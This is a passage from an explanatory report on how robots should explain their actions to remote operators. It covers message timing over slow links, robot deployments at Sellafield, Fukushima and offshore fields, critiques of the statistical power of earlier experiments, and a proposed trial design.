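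Live video is impossible at this rate, so a sentence about wet grating gives the operator something they cannot see for themselves. That makes a pushed reason more valuable than it was to the participants in the rescue experiment. The limited capacity also makes it more important to leave out what the operator does not need. For the stopped robot, the messages might be divided like this:

| When to send it | What to send | Why then |
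|---|---|---|
| At once, unasked | "14:32. Stopped on side walkway. Grating wet, no dry way back. Gauges 8–12 unread." | The stop threatens the mission, and the operator may misread it |
| On request | A photograph of the grating, the estimate of grip and the routes the robot rejected | The operator needs these only to check or overrule the decision |
| After the mission | A log of every detour, with reasons and images | The operator can study it without neglecting the robot |

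The stop lasts much longer than the message delay, so the message is still useful when it arrives. A 15-second detour is over before the operator can read about it, so the robot can record the reason in the log instead. If a detour takes several minutes, the robot should report it at the start, because the operator might otherwise send a stop command based on an outdated position.

Explaining before an action is useful only if the robot waits long enough for a reply. Suppose it asks permission to cross a wet patch and the operator takes 30 seconds to decide. If the request takes 21 seconds and the reply takes 20, the robot has to wait about 71 seconds. That wait is reasonable before a crossing near an unguarded edge, but if the robot asked before each of 40 minor detours, it would spend about 47 minutes waiting.

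When the connection breaks, messages accumulate while the operator receives nothing. If the robot sends them in order once contact returns, the operator may read three old explanations of minor detours before learning that the robot has stopped. The interface should therefore show the robot's current state and the reason for it first, and mark each older message with the time it describes. A request for help should take priority over a photograph that is still transmitting.

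The post-mission log should record both when the robot crossed wet grating and when it turned aside. An operator who read only about the detours could think that the robot avoids every wet surface. Grouping similar events would keep the log short. For example, it could report that the robot crossed six wet stretches, went round nine and stopped at one, with photographs of the closest calls.

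## Whether the findings carry over to working sites

Most experiments on robot explanations used simulations, videos or short laboratory tasks. How far their results apply to a working site depends partly on how autonomous the robot is, since an operator who is steering a robot already knows why it turned.

### How operators supervise robots now

At Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, operators use a customised version of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* lists inspections, 3D scans and radiation measurements among the robot's tasks. In March 2025, Sellafield Ltd announced that operators had controlled Spot from outside the site for the first time, using live video in an immersive room at a science park. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time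 at Sellafield* describes a trial of more direct control, in which software turned an operator's hand movements into commands for Spot's arm, which swabbed blue chalk used in place of radioactive contamination.

People also steer the robots at Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese plant where three reactors melted down in 2011. *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit 3 PCV Internal Investigation* (2026), a report by the plant's owner, TEPCO, describes 95-gram drones that entered the Unit 3 containment vessel in March 2026 through a pipe about 14 centimetres wide. TEPCO planned to fly one drone at a time for ten minutes, on routes based on rehearsals with a mock-up. According to a TEPCO timeline (2026), on the first day the crew switched on the equipment at 9:31, launched the first drone at 11:34 and finished at 12:24. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor*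 (2026) reports that in October TEPCO began inspecting Unit 2 with a robotic arm that carries several cameras. The remotely operated arm can extend to about 22 metres, according to The Japan News' *Fukushima N-Plant Debris Retrieval Robot to Be Deployed* (2026).

Offshore energy companies are making more use of autonomy. Marine Technology News' *Saipem’s Underwater Drone Carries Out Autonomous Survey at Njord Field* (2026) describes Hydrone-R, a drone that stays on the seabed at an Equinor field off Norway. It surveyed an area of coral autonomously, without a cable or support vessel, though operators have controlled it remotely on other missions. Another Norwegian company, Aker BP, is testing whether an inspection robot on its unmanned Fenris platform fits the way its staff work.

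Offshore's *Taurob robot begins trial run on North Sea Fenris platform* reports that Aker BP will assess the robot's reliability and cost, and how usable it is for people offshore and onshore.

Rescue robots have been slower to become autonomous. Chiou and colleagues wrote in 2021 that these robots were still mostly remote-controlled tools that needed highly trained handlers. In 2026, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory described a trial with self-driving vehicles in an empty shop. The vehicles let an operator switch to remote control.

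None of these accounts mentions a robot with learned behaviour or an interface that gives reasons in sentences. This is only weak evidence that sites have neither, because public announcements seldom describe software or operators' screens in detail. Sellafield Ltd plans to improve situation awareness visually, by linking the robots' data to 3D visualisation tools and digital twins (virtual copies of the plant).

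Robots at Fukushima may become more autonomous. Kim (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports that the Japanese government and TEPCO plan a consortium on robots under autonomous AI control, with inspection drones among the candidates. Until such robots are in use, findings about explaining why a robot chose a detour apply mainly to machines like Hydrone-R, though operators who steer their robots still need explanations of faults.

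### A fault outside the list

TEPCO had such a fault before its drones could fly. According to its February 2026 report on the Unit 3 investigation, the device that carried the drones into the vessel stopped about 50 centimetres into the access pipe during tests and could reverse but not go forward. Using extra cameras, TEPCO found that two sections of pipe were slightly out of line. Its provisional explanation was that the passage had become too narrow and the device's crawler track had lost its grip.

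Engineers then built two copies of the pipe, one transparent and one 3D-printed from a scan, and drove a model of the device through them. They found that its middle tyres were catching on a small step further back. The pipes were out of line, which put too much of the device's weight on those tyres for it to climb the step, so the track spun. TEPCO replaced the two middle tyres with ten and gave the track more grip. The first drone flew ten weeks after TEPCO announced the fault.

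A message that the track was slipping would have been true, but it would not have shown the engineers that they needed to change the tyres. In the video study of failed inspection missions, by contrast, participants chose the cause from a list, and the robot's fullest messages always included it. An interface could do well in that test and still give operators little help with a fault its designers did not foresee.

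### MIRIAM at sea

In *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications*, Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues (2018) took the language interface MIRIAM out of the simulator and connected it to a real underwater vehicle surveying the bed of a Scottish sea loch. The vehicle sent its data by sound to a small surface craft, which relayed them by WiFi to a control room ashore. An operator there could follow the mission on the SeeTrack map and question MIRIAM about it.

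The acoustic modems could send at most 13.9 kilobits per second, so a 50-kilobyte photograph would take about 29 seconds even when the link worked well.

The trials took six days, spread over about six weeks, and exposed two problems that had not appeared in simulation. Simulated vehicles were always available over WiFi, so MIRIAM's software was not ready for a vehicle that came in and out of contact. The real vehicle also formatted its messages differently. MIRIAM still relayed the mission plan and objectives correctly, but the difference affected the vehicle's GPS location. An operator ashore could easily believe a wrong position if the interface stated it in a clear sentence.

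Robb and colleagues considered the trials a success, which is fair for a test of the equipment, but they reported no measurements of the operator's awareness, trust, workload or reliance. MIRIAM could explain some behaviours by then, but the published results concern questions about the mission's progress and the vehicle's state. They also claim that an earlier simulator study had shown MIRIAM to improve experienced operators' awareness, but that study could not show this because it had no comparison group without the chat.

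### How studies differ from workplaces

The table compares four of the experiments with two deployments. The last column is partly a judgement about what could go wrong.

| Setting | People | Robot | Behaviour | Time | Robot errors | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue robot, pushed or pulled explanations | 60 from a university and its surroundings, average age 22 | Simulated | Hidden person with a script | Two 20-minute missions | None | A worse map |
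| Collapsed building, explanations or status display | 61 from a university community | Recorded simulation | Scripted | 14 and 21 minutes | Two stoppages, then six | Lost points and time |
| Scouting robot | 140 online | Simulated | Programmed | Three missions of eight buildings | None, or about one call in six | Simulated death, lost time |
| Failed inspection missions | 238 online | Simulated, on video | Scripted | Seven short videos | Five failures | None |
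| Fukushima Unit 3 drones | Crew with mock-up training | Real | Remote-controlled | Ten-minute flights, up to 11 days planned | Delivery device stuck before the first flight | Long delay, loss of access |
| Hydrone-R at Njord | Professional operators | Real | Autonomous and remote-controlled | Up to 240 days on the seabed without a break | Not published | Damage to subsea equipment |

None of these experiments involved people who inspect nuclear sites. Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed nuclear operators, but with plant automation instead of a robot. How a nuclear inspection crew would respond to a robot's explanations is therefore still unknown.

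Some of the differences in the table could reverse a result as well as weaken it. In *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of research on remotely operated ground robots, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that experienced operators tend to be better at predicting how a robot will handle terrain and to stay aware with limited feedback, while novices often rely on explicit feedback and take fewer risks. An explanation that helps a novice could therefore distract an expert. But an expert is also better able to notice when an explanation doesn't fit the conditions, such as one about wet grating on a dry day.

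Crews at working sites may have rehearsed the job too. *Fuel Removal at Fukushima Reactor Going Smoothly* (2026) describes workers who practised repeatedly on mock fuel assemblies, almost identical to the real ones in shape and weight, before they began removing spent fuel by remote control. Workers this well prepared need few explanations of routine steps. Explanations would be most useful to them when something happened that they had not rehearsed.

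A slower pace of work, by contrast, could make explanations more useful. Chiou and colleagues' robot met eight blockages and openings in 20 minutes, an average of one every two and a half minutes. An operator with an hour between events has time to read, so an explanation that made no clear difference in the experiment might help on a quiet shift. It might also draw the operator's attention back to a robot they had stopped watching. But an operator who has read hundreds of dull messages may stop opening them and miss an important one.

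Short studies can overestimate or underestimate how useful a chat window will be over time. Operators may use it eagerly in the first week and ignore it by the sixth, but they may also need several weeks to learn which messages matter.

Robots also change between missions. TEPCO plans a second set of drone flights with essentially the same equipment but better communications, partly to reach places where the drones could not fly in March. An operator who remembers those places will have to revise that knowledge. Changes to a learned policy are harder to spot because the robot looks the same. An update that made the legged robot less cautious could leave experienced operators trusting it too much.

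The consequences of a mistake could themselves affect how much operators rely on a robot's advice. The access pipe at Unit 3 was the only one TEPCO could use, and a crew that might block it has good reason to check every recommendation, whatever the explanation. Participants working with the scouting robot followed more good advice when they received useful explanations, but they risked only a simulated death.

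Operators at working sites may also be able to share the task, whereas nearly all the experiments tested people working alone. Sellafield Ltd says that Spot can stream information to experts at any location. One person could read the robot's explanations while another watched the camera feed, which would remove much of the conflict between reading and looking.

### How many people a study needs

Many of the studies are too small even as tests of what happens in a simulator. Calculations made before the two Arizona State University rescue studies showed how many people each needed to detect a medium-sized difference. Chiou and colleagues needed 60 for a 90% chance of detecting it, and the collapsed-building study needed 48 for an 80% chance. This chance is called a study's power.

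Both figures match the standard calculation for an interaction, which here would mean that the difference between conditions changes from the first mission to the second. This appears to be the wrong calculation, because the researchers mainly wanted to know whether the conditions differed overall, and detecting an overall difference takes many more people.

The calculation depends on a quantity called the noncentrality parameter, which measures how strongly a real effect should stand out from chance:

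for an interaction = N × m × f² ÷ (1 − r)

for an overall difference = N × m × f² ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

In the formulas, N is the number of people, m is the number of missions each person does, r is the correlation between one person's scores on different missions, and f is the size of the effect. For a medium effect (f = 0.25), two missions and a correlation of 0.5, the formulas simplify to N ÷ 4 for the interaction and N ÷ 12 for the overall difference. In a study with four conditions, the result must be roughly 11 to 12 for 80% power and about 15 for 90%.

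| People | Value for interaction | Power | Value for overall difference | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 12 | 80% | 4 | about 32% |
| 60 | 15 | 90% | 5 | about 40% |
| 136 | 34 | over 99% | 11.3 | 80% |

A study of 60 people would therefore be more likely to miss a medium overall difference than to find it. The required total of 136 depends on the assumed correlation between people's scores on the two missions. It falls to about 112 if the correlation is 0.2 and rises to about 164 if it is 0.8, because a second mission adds little information when people score similarly on both.

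Chiou and colleagues planned their experiment to detect an effect of .06 (partial eta squared). The observed effect of condition on awareness was larger, at .09, but it was not statistically significant. Chance alone would produce an average of about .05 in a study of this size, so the results are compatible with both no effect and a useful one.

The collapsed-building study found an overall difference between groups because its baseline group did much worse than the others, but it was much less likely to detect a difference between explanations and a good display.

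### A trial that could settle the question

A better trial would recruit trained operators and use a robot with a learned policy whose failures engineers had already mapped. Suppose that the legged robot sometimes mistakes glare on dry grating for water and stops needlessly, and sometimes mistakes an oily deck for a dry one and walks onto it. Because the researchers know the causes, they can write explanations that are true even when the robot is wrong. Everyone would have the camera feed and a simple map, and the researchers would assign each operator at random to one of four arms:

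| Arm | Live status display | Message when wet grating stops the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Yes | None |
| True explanations | No | "Stopped because the grating ahead is wet and there is no dry way round." |
| Uninformative sentences | No | "Stopped because the way ahead does not meet the conditions for walking." |
| Display plus explanations | Yes | "Stopped because the grating ahead is wet and there is no dry way round." |

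The uninformative sentence is fluent, not false and about as long as the true explanation, but it gives the operator nothing to act on. If trust rises as much with these sentences as with true explanations, the rise comes from the wording rather than the information. Comparing the first arm with the fourth would show whether explanations add anything to a good display. A fifth arm, with the display and uninformative sentences, could separate the benefit of the reasons from the distraction of extra text, but it would require more operators.

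The trial could last six weeks. Twice a week, each operator would do a simulator session in which the researchers froze the task, hid the screens and asked about the situation. On ordinary shifts, the software would record whether the operator accepted, checked or overrode each of the robot's calls. Operators would rate their workload after every session. After the fourth week, the engineers would update the policy so that it made different mistakes, and the researchers would measure how quickly each group noticed.

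Several weeks of records are necessary because reliable robots seldom make mistakes. An operator who judges ten of the robot's calls per shift judges 300 in 30 shifts. If the robot is wrong 4% of the time, that operator sees about 12 mistakes, but might see none in a single shift. The researchers could save time by making the robot fail more often, but operators would watch it more closely than they would at work.

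Repeated sessions also reduce the number of operators needed. With 12 sessions per operator and a correlation of 0.5 between the same operator's sessions, the formula gives about 100 operators to detect an overall difference between the four arms. Even with more sessions, the study would still need about 90. Comparing two particular arms takes about 35 operators per arm, or 140 across all four, and more with a correction for multiple comparisons.

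If every operator worked in all four arms in turn, about 24 operators might be enough to detect an overall difference. But operators who moved to an arm without explanations would still remember what earlier explanations had taught them about the robot, so the study could not cleanly compare working with explanations to working without them. Pooling operators from several companies would be better, since few sites are likely to have 140 operators.

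The dangerous mistakes would have to happen in a simulator or at a test site. Offshore Engineer's *Equinor Launches Marine Robotics Test Center for Offshore Ops* describes a possible site for underwater robots, beside an operating gas plant, with test areas at depths of 25, 140 and 250 metres. Equinor is also paying for trials to validate autonomous inspection behaviour, according to Marine Technology News' *PXGEO Secures Equinor Deal for Autonomous Subsea Inspection Trials*. Such trials could record when a robot fails, which researchers need to know before they can judge whether an operator's trust is warranted.

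The researchers should decide before the trial what would count as success. A reasonable standard is that operators with the display and explanations answer more questions correctly in the last two weeks than those with the display alone, accept no more of the robot's wrong judgements and report no higher workload. To rule out a harmful increase in accepted wrong judgements, they would also have to set the largest increase they would tolerate and recruit enough operators to detect it.
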